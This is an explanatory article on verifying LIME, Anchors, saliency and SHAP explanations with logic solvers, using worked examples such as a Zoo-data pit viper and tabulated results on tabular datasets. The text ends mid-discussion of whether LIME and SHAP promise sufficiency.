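# Checking LIME, Anchors and Saliency Explanations Against Formal Sufficiency Guarantees

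## How LIME, Anchors and saliency maps explain a prediction

Feature-based explanation methods identify the parts of an input behind a machine-learning model's prediction. People use them because many accurate models are too large to understand directly. Nobody can trace a prediction through several hundred decision trees or millions of network weights. LIME, Anchors and gradient saliency maps, introduced between 2013 and 2018, are among the best known of these methods. They find explanations by testing altered inputs or computing a gradient. Researchers call them heuristic because they don't prove that an explanation holds for the model. Formal explainability, a separate line of work, translates the model into logic or arithmetic and uses a solver to prove or refute statements about it. The same solvers can check the explanations that heuristic methods produce.

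A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input consists of features, such as a person's occupation or the brightness of a pixel. An instance is one input with a value for every feature, and the class the model gives it is the prediction. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) uses a simplified version of *adult*, a census dataset for training models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One instance is a husband with a high-school education who works in sales for 40 to 45 hours a week, and the paper's models predict the higher income for him. An explanation would pick out some of his six features, perhaps occupation and education but not sex.

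For an image, the features are pixels, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels called superpixels. Inception, a Google image classifier whose predictions several of the early papers explain, might label a photograph "zebra". The explanation would then mark the region of the photograph that led to that label.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that the method uses only the inputs it sends to the model and the outputs it gets back.

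LIME starts by rewriting the instance as a list of components that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or the superpixels of an image. It makes altered copies by switching off a random selection of components (in an image, by greying out patches) and asks the model for its output on every copy. It then fits a linear model g to those outputs by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

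over all the copies z. Here f(z) is the output of the model under study, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks quickly as z gets further from the original, so that nearby copies dominate the fit. The user also sets a limit K on how many components may have a non-zero coefficient. LIME returns those K components, each with a positive or negative weight. In the authors' illustration a model diagnoses flu: sneezing and headache get weights in favour of the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue gets a weight against it.

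LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. One explanation showed that the classifier relied on message headers. The highest-weighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, promises local fidelity, meaning that an explanation should match "how the model behaves in the vicinity of the instance being predicted". It adds that fidelity near one instance does not imply fidelity elsewhere, and that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the instance, there may be no faithful linear explanation. It suggests measuring the quality of the fit on the sampled copies and showing it to the user. Because this measure is an average over samples,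 a good fit does not establish what the model does on any particular altered input, including one where every feature outside the top K changes at once.

### Anchors

A LIME explanation does not show which other inputs it applies to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) illustrates this with the word "not". LIME can give "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad", and a reader who applies that weight to a sentence containing "not good" will misjudge the word's effect.

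Anchors returns an if-then rule instead of weights. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the rule is that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the model predicts a positive review. For one prediction on the *adult* dataset, the rule is that if a person is married, lives in the United States and works more than 45 hours a week, the model predicts an income over $50,000. For an image, the rule is a set of superpixels. In an earlier workshop paper, *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) kept a few patches of a zebra photograph and pasted random other images over the rest. Inception still predicted "zebra" about 95% of the time, without needing patches that showed four legs or even a head.

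The search for a rule runs from general to specific:

1. Begin with the empty rule, which fits every input.
2. Form candidates by adding one condition that the instance meets.
3. For each candidate, draw altered inputs that satisfy it and estimate how often the model repeats its original prediction. For a table, this means keeping the features in the rule and filling in the rest of the row from the data.
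4. Keep the most promising candidates (ten, in the published experiments) and extend them again, until some rule reaches the required rate. Among the rules that do, prefer the one that applies to the most inputs.

The informal promise is strong. An anchor holds the prediction in place so that "changes to the rest of the feature values of the instance do not matter". The definition is weaker. A rule A that fits the instance x is an anchor if

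E[1(f(z) = f(x))] ≥ τ, with z drawn from D(z | A),

which means that the model repeats its prediction on at least a share τ of the altered inputs that satisfy the rule. The authors set τ to 0.95, so a rule that fails on one altered input in twenty still qualifies, and D, the perturbation distribution, decides which altered inputs come up at all. They did not hide this. The workshop paper has "with high probability" in the same sentence as the promise, and the 2018 paper follows the promise with "(almost) always the same" and puts "sufficient" in quotation marks. But a reader who takes away only the slogan will expect more than the method delivers.

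The Anchors paper reports a study in which 26 students were asked to predict a model's output on new instances, answering only when very confident. On the *adult* dataset, after one explanation, students who had seen an anchor were right in 100% of the predictions they made, compared with 68.3% for students who had seen a LIME explanation. However, the anchor group answered in only 43.1% of cases, compared with 89.2% for the LIME group. After a second explanation, accuracy was similar, at 87.4% for anchors and 89.9% for LIME.

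Anchors' rules can become long when a prediction is close to the model's decision boundary. One model gave a man a probability of only 0.57 of earning more than $50,000, and the rule for that prediction needed nine of his twelve features. The authors concede that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases. The Alan Turing Institute also lists as a limitation that the method has to divide continuous features into ranges, whose thresholds can be arbitrary. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, report that the official implementation for text differs from the 2018 paper. It replaces words with a placeholder instead of similar words, and it looks for the shortest rule instead of the most widely applicable one.

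### Gradient saliency

Saliency maps are older and simpler. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score a network gives to a class. If the score were a linear function of the pixels, the size of each pixel's coefficient would settle the ranking. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

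S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the derivative of the score S at I₀.

A pixel's saliency is the absolute value of its entry in w or, in a colour image, the largest absolute value among its entries for the colour channels. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map. The map gives every pixel a value, so selecting a definite set of pixels requires a cut-off. When Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to outline objects, they treated the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as a sample of the foreground.

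In "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks", Simonyan et al. claimed only that a high saliency value marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot. They expected such pixels to lie on the object and tested this in a 2013 contest for locating objects in images. Their method had a 46.4% error rate, compared with 29.9% for the winning system, which, unlike theirs, was trained on the task. They did not suggest that the remaining pixels could change freely without changing the label.

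The slope can mislead even as a measure of influence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that score features, points out that a feature can change the prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero, because the model is flat at that point. A slope describes only very small changes, so a pixel that has no effect when its value changes slightly may still flip the label when its value changes more.

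### Related methods and present use

The same experiments also include SHAP and SIS (sufficient input subsets). SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), gives each feature an importance value. This value is a weighted average, with fixed weights, of the change in output when the feature is added to each possible group of the others. SIS, introduced in *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), looks for a minimal set of features that keeps the model's score above a threshold after replacing all the others with average values.

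These methods are still in everyday use. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) calls SHAP and LIME the two most widely adopted techniques for interpreting black-box models after training. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods, and 70.6% had used a method that scores features. Ease of implementation or good documentation guided the choice of method for 52.9%, and rigorous research backing did so for 29.4%. Not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation was a difficulty for 44.1%. Formal checking could help with this, though the sample is small and people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond.

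Sarpong and Commey argue that every feature-scoring method relies on assumptions. LIME's weights, for example, depend on which altered inputs count as near. They want authors to report such choices along with the scores. Descriptions of Anchors are often less careful. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) first describe its rules as "sufficient conditions" for a prediction and give the probability threshold only in the formal definitions. They cite uses in COVID-19 triage and vegetation mapping, and they speed the method up for large language models because a single explanation can otherwise take hours in some settings. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems in production, goes further and presents an anchor's statistics as direct support for legal requirements under the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act.

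### The models and the programs that check them

Researchers have run formal checks on a few types of model. A decision list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits the input gives the class. Boosted trees are small decision trees that each add a number to a class's score. In the three-tree example of Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, the trees contribute 0.1063, 0.0707 and −0.0128 for the salesman. The sum is positive, so the model predicts the higher income. If his occupation changes to service work, the second tree contributes −0.2231 instead, which makes the sum negative and flips the prediction.

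Two kinds of neural network are relevant here. A binarized network restricts its weights and activations to two values, so logic can describe it exactly. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, so the network as a whole is piecewise linear.

A verifier is a program that takes a model, a set of inputs and a property, and then proves that the property holds for every input in the set, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. SAT and SMT solvers can serve as verifiers. A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or reports that none exist ("unsatisfiable"). An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic, such as sums of tree scores.

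Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, show how to encode boosted trees as a logical formula. In their example, a model that classifies animals, the tree for "amphibian" tests whether the animal has a tail. It becomes two constraints, which set the tree's score to −0.0547 if the animal has a tail and 0.0079 if it doesn't. Further constraints add up the scores for each class. To check an explanation, they fix the features it names, leave the others free, and add a constraint that the original class does not win. They then run Z3, an SMT solver, on all the constraints. If the result is "unsatisfiable", no combination of the free features can change the prediction. Otherwise, Z3 returns feature values for an animal that fits the explanation but gets a different label.

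A neural network verifier determines whether any input in a set the user specifies can produce an unwanted output. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a toy ReLU network with three inputs. On the input (0, 1, 1), the network scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46, so it predicts class 2. Suppose the second and third inputs stay at 1 while the first can take any value from 0 to 1. Calculating the range of possible values layer by layer shows that the score for class 1 stays between 15 and 22, and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. Because these ranges do not overlap, the network must predict class 2 for every value of the first input from 0 to 1, which is established without sampling any of them.

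For ReLU networks, a verifier can in principle answer such questions exactly, because the network is piecewise linear. Many verifiers save time by computing bounds looser than the true ranges. If these loose bounds overlap, the verifier has to tighten them or stop without an answer.

A verifier also needs more access to the model than the methods it checks. LIME and Anchors only query the model, and saliency maps need its gradients. Ignatiev and colleagues could check the animal classifier with Z3 only because they had access to every tree in it and could encode the trees as constraints.

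## What it means for features to suffice for a prediction

A verifier needs a precise property to check. For an explanation that names a set of features, that property is sufficiency: the named features force the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, gives a small example, a decision list that decides whether an animal is a dolphin:

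1. If the animal has gills, it is not a dolphin.
2. Otherwise, if it has many teeth, it is a dolphin.
3. Otherwise, if its length is 4, it is not a dolphin.
4. Otherwise, it is a dolphin.

The list labels an animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and a length of 5 as a dolphin. Gills, teeth and beak have two possible values each and length has three, so there are 24 possible animals. Four of them have no gills and a length of 5. The list labels all four as dolphins, so "no gills" and "length 5" suffice for that label.

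In general, let f be the model, x the instance and Z the set of allowed inputs. A set S of features is a sufficient explanation of the prediction f(x) if

f(z) = f(x) for every z in Z that has the same values as x on all the features in S.

Unlike the definition of an anchor, this condition has no threshold. An explanation is incorrect if Z contains even one counterexample, which is an allowed input that agrees with the explanation but gets a different prediction.

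In this section, Z is the whole feature space, including combinations of feature values that no real animal or person has. A narrower Z makes the condition easier to satisfy. Each numerical feature ranges over an interval, as in the definition for neural networks in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026).

### Minimal and smallest explanations

Sufficiency alone is too easy to achieve. The complete list of an instance's feature values always suffices, because only that instance matches it. Even a model that people can read may produce explanations with many unnecessary features. Marques-Silva gives the example of a decision tree trained on tic-tac-toe boards. For one board, the path through the tree tests five squares. Those five values suffice for the prediction, but so do just two of them, an x at top right and an x at bottom right.

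A sufficient explanation is minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient, and redundant otherwise. Minimal sufficient explanations are also called abductive explanations (AXps) or prime implicant explanations.

To test whether a sufficient set of features is minimal, it is enough to try removing each feature on its own, without trying every combination. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) derive this in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* from the property that fixing more features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. If a smaller subset were sufficient, adding back all but one of the missing features would give another sufficient set, and the single removals would have found it.

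The smallest explanation is the one with the fewest features. It is always minimal, but a minimal explanation can be larger. Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant owns a house or has both a job and savings. For someone with all three, "house" and "job and savings" are both minimal explanations, but only "house" is the smallest.

### The check as a solver query

Listing all the matching inputs works for the dolphin example, but the number of inputs doubles with every yes/no feature left free, and 30 free features give more than a billion. As with the animal classifier above, a solver can instead search for a counterexample with a single query. The query combines three conditions: the features in S have the values they have in x, the constraints that encode the model hold, and the prediction is not f(x). The explanation is sufficient exactly when the solver finds that these conditions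 cannot all hold at once.

The user doesn't have to trust that answer, because SAT and SMT solvers can output a proof that a separate program can validate, as Ignatiev points out in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*.

### The pit viper and the toad

Ignatiev and colleagues demonstrate the check on the animal classifier whose "tail" tree appeared above. The training data, Zoo, describe animals by 17 features and sort them into seven classes. The model has one tree per class, each with a single split, and predicts the class with the highest score. The table gives the leaf values Ignatiev reports, rounded to four places, and the resulting scores for two animals in the dataset.

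| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no | Pit viper | Toad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 | **0.0079** |
| Bird | feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0550 | −0.0550 | −0.0550 |
| Invertebrate | backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 | −0.0550 |
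| Mammal | milk? | 0.3115 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | **0.0290** | −0.0445 |

The pit viper has a tail, a backbone and venom, and it has no feathers, milk, fins or legs. Its only positive score is for "reptile", so the model labels it a reptile.

Anchors explains this prediction with the rule "no hair, no milk, not toothed, no fins". The toad satisfies all four conditions, but the model labels it an amphibian. Of the seven questions, the toad differs from the viper only in having no tail and no venom. The missing tail raises its amphibian score from −0.0547 to 0.0079, and the missing venom lowers its reptile score from 0.0290 to −0.0445. The label flips only when both change. The model would still label the toad a reptile if it had venom but no tail (0.0290 against 0.0079 for amphibian), or a tail but no venom (−0.0445 against −0.0537 for mammal,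 the next class).

The table also shows why the rule is flawed. No tree tests for hair or teeth, so two of the rule's four conditions have no effect on this model. The other two keep the mammal and fish scores low but leave the results of five tests undetermined. The toad is a row in the dataset, and Ignatiev found many similar examples. The share of inputs on which the rule holds is a separate matter, covered in the discussion of precision.

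Ignatiev and colleagues' solver-based tool, XPlainer, gives this explanation instead: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. These six features fix every score except the one for "reptile", and the highest of the fixed scores is −0.0537. The reptile score is 0.0290 with venom and −0.0445 without it. Both are higher than −0.0537, so the model predicts "reptile" either way.

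This explanation leaves out "venomous", although that is the only feature the reptile tree uses. A correct explanation can therefore omit a feature that the model uses, because the features it includes are enough to determine the prediction.

The table yields a second explanation, with "venomous" in place of "tail". Venom fixes the reptile score at 0.0290. If the tail is free, the amphibian score can rise to at most 0.0079, which is still below the reptile score. The other five features keep the remaining scores below zero. This explanation is also minimal. Without "venomous", an animal like the viper but with neither tail nor venom is a counterexample, since it scores 0.0079 as an amphibian and −0.0445 as a reptile. Freeing any of the other five features lets some class reach at least 0.1088.

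This prediction has no other minimal explanations. Changing any one of the five shared features alone can flip the label, so every sufficient explanation must contain all five, together with "tail" or "venomous". Both explanations have six features, so they are also the smallest possible.

One prediction can therefore have several correct explanations. If two methods return different features for the same prediction, both may be right, and Marques-Silva suggests interpreting such disagreements this way. But a disagreement doesn't show that either explanation is right, so the solver still has to check each one.

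### Finding a minimal explanation

The procedure that finds a minimal explanation goes back to Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. It works by deletion:

1. Start with all the feature values of the instance, which are certain to suffice.
2. Free one feature and ask the solver whether the prediction can now change.
3. If it cannot change, leave the feature free from then on. If it can, fix the feature again and keep it.
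4. Go on to the next feature until every feature has had its turn.

One pass over the features is enough, because a feature that must stay fixed when many others are fixed must still stay fixed after some of those others are freed.

The 2019 paper applies the procedure to a bear, which the model labels a mammal. Ten of the 17 features appear in no tree, so the procedure can discard them immediately. The remaining values are milk, a backbone, no feathers, no venom, no fins, no tail and not six legs.

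The procedure first tests "no feathers". Freeing this feature lets the bird score rise to 0.2853, but milk keeps the mammal score at 0.3115, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the procedure drops the feature. (The 2019 paper prints the milk score as 0.3615, which doesn't change any step.) The procedure then tests "milk". With feathers already free, the solver can choose an animal that has feathers and gives no milk, which the model labels a bird, so the procedure keeps "milk". Freeing the other five features lets the invertebrate score rise to 0.1088, reptile to 0.0290, fish to 0.1946 and bug to 0.1842, while amphibian is already at its maximum of 0.0079. None of these reaches the mammal score, so the procedure drops all five features. Only "milk" remains, which means this model labels every animal that gives milk a mammal.

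The order of the tests can affect the result. For the pit viper, testing "venomous" before "tail" removes "venomous" and keeps "tail", while the opposite order produces the other explanation. A user who cares more about some features than others can choose the order accordingly.

Checking one explanation takes a single NP query, which searches for a counterexample that may be hard to find but is easy to confirm. The deletion procedure makes one such query per feature. For some simple models, including single decision trees, each check takes only polynomial time.

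Finding the smallest explanation is harder than finding a minimal one, because minimality only compares an explanation with its own subsets, and the smallest explanation may be a different set. The 2018 paper's algorithm finds it using counterexamples. For example, the model labels an animal "amphibian" if it differs from the viper only in having neither tail nor venom, so every sufficient explanation of the viper's label must contain "tail" or "venomous". The algorithm collects these requirements, finds the smallest set of features that meets them all, and uses the solver to check whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, the new counterexample adds another requirement. The first set to pass is a smallest explanation, because every sufficient explanation must meet the same requirements. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan,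 Huang and Katz, 2026) cites earlier proofs that the problem is NP-hard even for a single decision tree. For neural networks it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which researchers believe is a level above NP.

### Importance, necessity and other measures

People also judge explanations by several other measures that are easy to confuse with sufficiency. A good or bad score on one of these measures doesn't establish whether an explanation has counterexamples.

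LIME, SHAP and saliency maps score each feature instead of selecting a set of features, and a feature that suffices for the prediction can still score 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example: a decision tree with three features that predicts class 1 whenever feature 1 has the value 1. For an instance with that value, feature 1 alone is the only minimal explanation, but its exact SHAP score is 0. Features 2 and 3, which appear in no minimal explanation, score 0.083 and −0.5.

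SHAP scores a feature by how much fixing it changes the average output, weighted over all groupings of the other features. If nothing else is fixed, fixing feature 1 lowers the average from 17/12 to 1. If feature 3 is already fixed, fixing feature 1 raises the average from 1/2 to 1. The weighted changes over all the groupings sum to zero, so feature 1 gets a score of zero.

The problem does not depend on the tree's class labels (0, 1, 4 and 7), which make the example look artificial because the calculation treats them as quantities. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved that similar mismatches exist for functions with yes/no inputs and outputs, for any number of features above two or three. They consider this decisive against using Shapley values, the game-theoretic quantity behind SHAP, for explanation. That conclusion seems too strong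 for someone who wants to know about average effects, and the proof does not establish how often trained models behave like these functions. But it does mean that a high score is not evidence that a feature helps to force the label, and a zero is not evidence that it doesn't.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, note that methods like LIME and gradients sometimes do not specify the region where their linear approximation is accurate. It is then unclear which other inputs the explanation applies to. Their scores also need a cut-off before a solver can check them.

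A common way to test a feature is to change it alone and see whether the prediction changes. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva's 2018 paper contains a model for which this test and a test of sufficiency give opposite results. The model takes two whole numbers and outputs 2 if both are zero or less, and 1 otherwise. For the input (3, 2) it outputs 1. Either number alone suffices for that output, because the model outputs 1 whenever at least one number is positive. But changing either number alone never alters the output, so neither is necessary.

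Huang and colleagues define a feature as necessary if it belongs to every minimal explanation, relevant if it belongs to at least one, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. For the pit viper, the five shared features are necessary, while "tail" and "venomous" are relevant but not necessary. The other ten features are irrelevant, including hair and teeth, which appear in the Anchors explanation.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if their values vary while all other features stay fixed. The viper has six: each of the five necessary features by itself, and "tail" and "venomous" together. Every minimal sufficient explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Marques-Silva describes using this duality to compute one kind of explanation from the other.

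Researchers often evaluate saliency maps by adding or removing pixels in order of saliency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines the insertion metric as the average score of the original class as the evaluator restores pixels to a blurred copy of the image, starting with the highest-ranked. For deletion, the evaluator sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero and averages the remaining score. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explains that a good map should give a high insertion value and a low deletion value.

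Both metrics follow a single ranking and fill in the missing pixels in a single way. The Zoo model shows how this differs from sufficiency. Suppose the baseline is an animal with the answer "no" to all seven questions, and the evaluator tracks the raw reptile score. Restoring "venomous" first brings the score to 0.0290, its value for the viper, and nothing restored later can change it. No ranking could do better, but "venomous" is not sufficient, because the model labels a venomous animal with feathers a bird. The explanation with "tail" instead of "venomous" forces the label, but restoring its six features leaves the reptile score at −0.0445.

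The word "sufficiency" has weaker meanings in this literature. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), it is a metric that compares the model's confidence on the original input with its confidence when all but the k highest-ranked features are masked. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), which evaluates explanations written by language models, tests sufficiency by keeping one feature and removing or masking the other changeable ones. Dasgupta and colleagues use the word for a probability, which for Anchors is the same as precision.

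A masking test checks one altered input, and the result depends on the mask. For the viper, keeping "backbone" and "venomous" and setting the other five answers to "no" preserves the label "reptile", but only because the viper's answers for feathers, milk, fins and six legs are already "no". A solver would also check animals with feathers, which this test leaves out.

Researchers who use these metrics know that they depend on such choices. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) therefore alters the image in two ways in its evaluation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that insertion, deletion and two related metrics often rank the same methods differently, and that a plainly wrong map called Fake-CAM can outscore leading methods.

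In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues introduced randomisation tests, called "sanity checks", for saliency maps. These tests compare the map for a trained network with the map for a network that has randomised weights or was trained on shuffled labels. If the two maps look alike, the map does not reflect what the network learned. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, summarises their finding that some saliency methods barely respond to these changes.

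The test in that work and the solver's check measure different things, although Ignatiev and colleagues describe the conclusions of that work as similar to their own. A saliency map can change completely when the weights change and still highlight pixels that don't guarantee the label. An explanation that lists every feature is sufficient for any model, so it passes the solver's check, but it stays the same when the weights are random.

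## Incorrect, redundant or correct: the tests on tabular models

A solver can check a set of features but not a list of weights. Anchors already returns a set, so the query for the pit viper fixes the four features named in the Anchors rule. LIME and SHAP return positive and negative weights, so the tester must first decide which features make up the explanation, and that decision affects the result.

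Ribeiro and colleagues had a similar problem in 2016, when they compared LIME with an early version of Anchors on two tabular datasets. LIME does not supply a region around the instance for its explanations, so they had to assign one to each. With these regions, Anchors had higher precision than LIME at every level of coverage (the share of inputs to which an explanation applies). The later tests with a solver did not produce such a clear ranking.

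### Turning weights into a set of features

For each instance, Ignatiev and colleagues set K, the number of features LIME returns, to the size of a minimal sufficient explanation that their tool XPlainer had found. For the pit viper, LIME would have to return six features.

This setting helps LIME, because an ordinary user doesn't know how many features a prediction needs, and any list shorter than the smallest sufficient explanation is sure to fail. But it also means that one wrong choice makes the explanation incorrect, while a longer list could include a wrong feature and still be sufficient. The 17 features of the Zoo data can form 12,376 sets of six, and only two of those sets suffice for the viper.

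LIME can still produce a redundant explanation at this length. For the loan applicant with a house, a job and savings, the solver might find "job" and "savings", which would set K to two. LIME might then return "house" and "job", which suffice, although "house" alone would be enough.

In their 2022 tests, Yu and colleagues kept every feature whose weight favoured the prediction, however small the weight. This rule can give much longer lists, which are more likely to be sufficient but also more likely to include unnecessary features. Most of the sufficient explanations in those tests were redundant.

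Whether a set of scores passes can depend on the rule used to select features from it. One example is a small model from *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023). It has four yes/no features and outputs 1 if the fourth feature is 1 and exactly two of the first three are 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1) it outputs 0, and the only minimal sufficient explanation consists of the first three features. Their exact Shapley values are −0.12 each, and the fourth feature's is 0.17. Negative values favour an output of 0, so selecting the features with a favourable sign gives the correct explanation. Selecting the three largest values regardless of sign gives an incorrect one, because it includes the fourth feature and only two of the first three.

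### The XPlainer study

XPlainer checks and labels each explanation as follows:

1. Ask the solver for a counterexample. If there is one, label the explanation incorrect and try to repair it.
2. If there is none, try to remove features while the rest still force the prediction. If any can go, label the explanation redundant.
3. If none can go, label it correct.

"Correct" therefore means both sufficient and minimal. The 2019 paper calls the three outcomes optimistic, pessimistic and realistic. Each explanation gets only one label, and an explanation with a counterexample never reaches the second step. The viper's anchor includes hair and teeth, which have no effect on the model, but XPlainer would label it only "incorrect". The share of explanations labelled redundant therefore understates how many contain useless features.

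Ignatiev and colleagues ran this procedure on five public datasets. Three came from the Anchors paper, where Ribeiro and colleagues had used them to show the advantage of Anchors over LIME:

- *adult*, on income;
- *lending*, on whether a loan made through the website Lending Club will turn out badly;
- *recidivism*, on whether people released from North Carolina prisons in 1978 and 1980 reoffended.

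The other two datasets are *compas*, which covers the likelihood that a criminal defendant will reoffend, and *german*, which covers credit risk. Both had already appeared in fairness research.

For each dataset, the researchers trained one boosted-tree model with XGBoost on a random 80% of the data. Each model had 50 trees of depth three per class. Larger models were not much more accurate. The researchers then explained each unique row of the dataset once, because a model treats duplicate rows alike. A counterexample could be any combination of feature values.

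The 2019 paper covers LIME and Anchors. Ignatiev added SHAP in the 2020 overview but did not report a cut-off for its scores, so the SHAP results are harder to interpret. The table gives percentages of each dataset's unique rows.

| Dataset (rows) | Method | Incorrect | Redundant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (5,579) | LIME | 61.3 | 7.9 | 30.8 |
| | Anchors | 80.5 | 1.6 | 17.9 |
| | SHAP | 70.7 | 10.2 | 19.1 |
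| lending (4,414) | LIME | 24.0 | 0.4 | 75.6 |
| | Anchors | 3.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| | SHAP | 17.0 | 2.5 | 80.5 |
| recidivism (3,696) | LIME | 94.1 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| | Anchors | 99.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| | SHAP | 85.9 | 7.9 | 6.2 |
| compas (778) | LIME | 71.9 | 20.6 | 7.5 |
| | Anchors | 84.4 | 1.7 | 13.9 |
| | SHAP | 60.4 | 27.8 | 11.8 |
| german (1,000) | LIME | 85.3 | 14.6 | 0.1 |
| | Anchors | 99.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
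| | SHAP | 63.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 |

On every dataset except *lending*, each method's explanations were incorrect for at least 60% of the rows. When LIME or SHAP did find a sufficient set of features, it was often redundant, meaning that it included features that weren't needed to guarantee the prediction. In *german*, SHAP's explanations were sufficient for 37% of the rows, and all of those explanations were redundant. LIME's were sufficient for 14.7%, and nearly all of those were redundant. Anchors had few redundant explanations mainly because so few of its rules were sufficient.

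Anchors was incorrect more often than LIME on four of the five datasets. Ignatiev and colleagues found this surprising, since the developers of Anchors had presented it as an improvement on LIME. But the comparison favored LIME, because the solver set the number of features in its explanations, while Anchors determined the length of its own rules and usually included too few features. The results don't show that LIME would do better than Anchors without that help.

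The researchers who ran the study also develop the logic-based alternative, and they trained only one model per dataset. However, their negative verdicts are easy to check, because each comes with a counterexample that readers can run through the model. The larger limitation is that the labels do not show how often an explanation fails. An explanation is labeled incorrect whether it fails on one in a million matching inputs or on half of them.

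### Why *lending* is the exception

Explanation size accounts for much of the difference between datasets. The table compares the average number of features in Anchors' rules with the number needed for the predictions. XPlainer repaired or shortened the Anchors rules to get the minimal explanations, and computed the smallest ones separately.

| Dataset | Features in the data | Anchors' rule | Minimal explanation | Smallest explanation |
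|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 12 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| lending | 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| recidivism | 15 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| compas | 11 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| german | 21 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

Every prediction on *lending* needs at least one feature, so an average of 1.4 means that one feature value is enough for more than half of them. A search that adds one condition at a time can find such a feature in its first round. On *german*, the average rule is about four features shorter than the smallest explanation. Every prediction there needs at least three features, and every prediction on *recidivism* needs at least four, so any shorter rule is incorrect.

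A few rules instead included more features than they needed. For at least one row of *german*, Anchors returned all 21 features. That rule must be sufficient, but it is also redundant, because no minimal explanation XPlainer found for *german* had more than 15. Only three of the 1,000 rules for this dataset were sufficient, and two of those were redundant.

How short an explanation can be depends on the trained model as well as the loan data. In tests by Yu and colleagues, which used a finer encoding of the features, the smallest explanations for *lending* averaged 2.0 features with boosted trees but 5.3 with decision lists. A good result for Anchors on one model is therefore weak evidence about another model trained on the same data.

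Explanation length does not account for all of the errors. On *recidivism*, LIME named as many features as a minimal explanation contains, yet 94.1% of its explanations were incorrect. Even on *lending*, where it usually had to name only one or two features, it was incorrect for 24% of the rows, compared with 3% for Anchors. Anchors probably did better because it looks for sufficiency over a sample of inputs, which LIME does not do.

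The sizes also help explain why some of LIME's explanations were redundant, since K was the size of a minimal explanation, not the smallest one. On *lending*, minimal and smallest explanations have the same average size, and only 0.4% of LIME's explanations were redundant. On *compas* and *german*, minimal explanations are noticeably larger on average than the smallest ones, and 20.6% and 14.6% of LIME's explanations were redundant, respectively.

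### Whether LIME and SHAP promise sufficiency

LIME was presented as only locally faithful, and SHAP's scores describe average effects. Neither method came with a promise that its highest-ranked features would be enough to determine the label. A critic can therefore object that failing this test is not an error, and that the study mistakes one kind of explanation for another.

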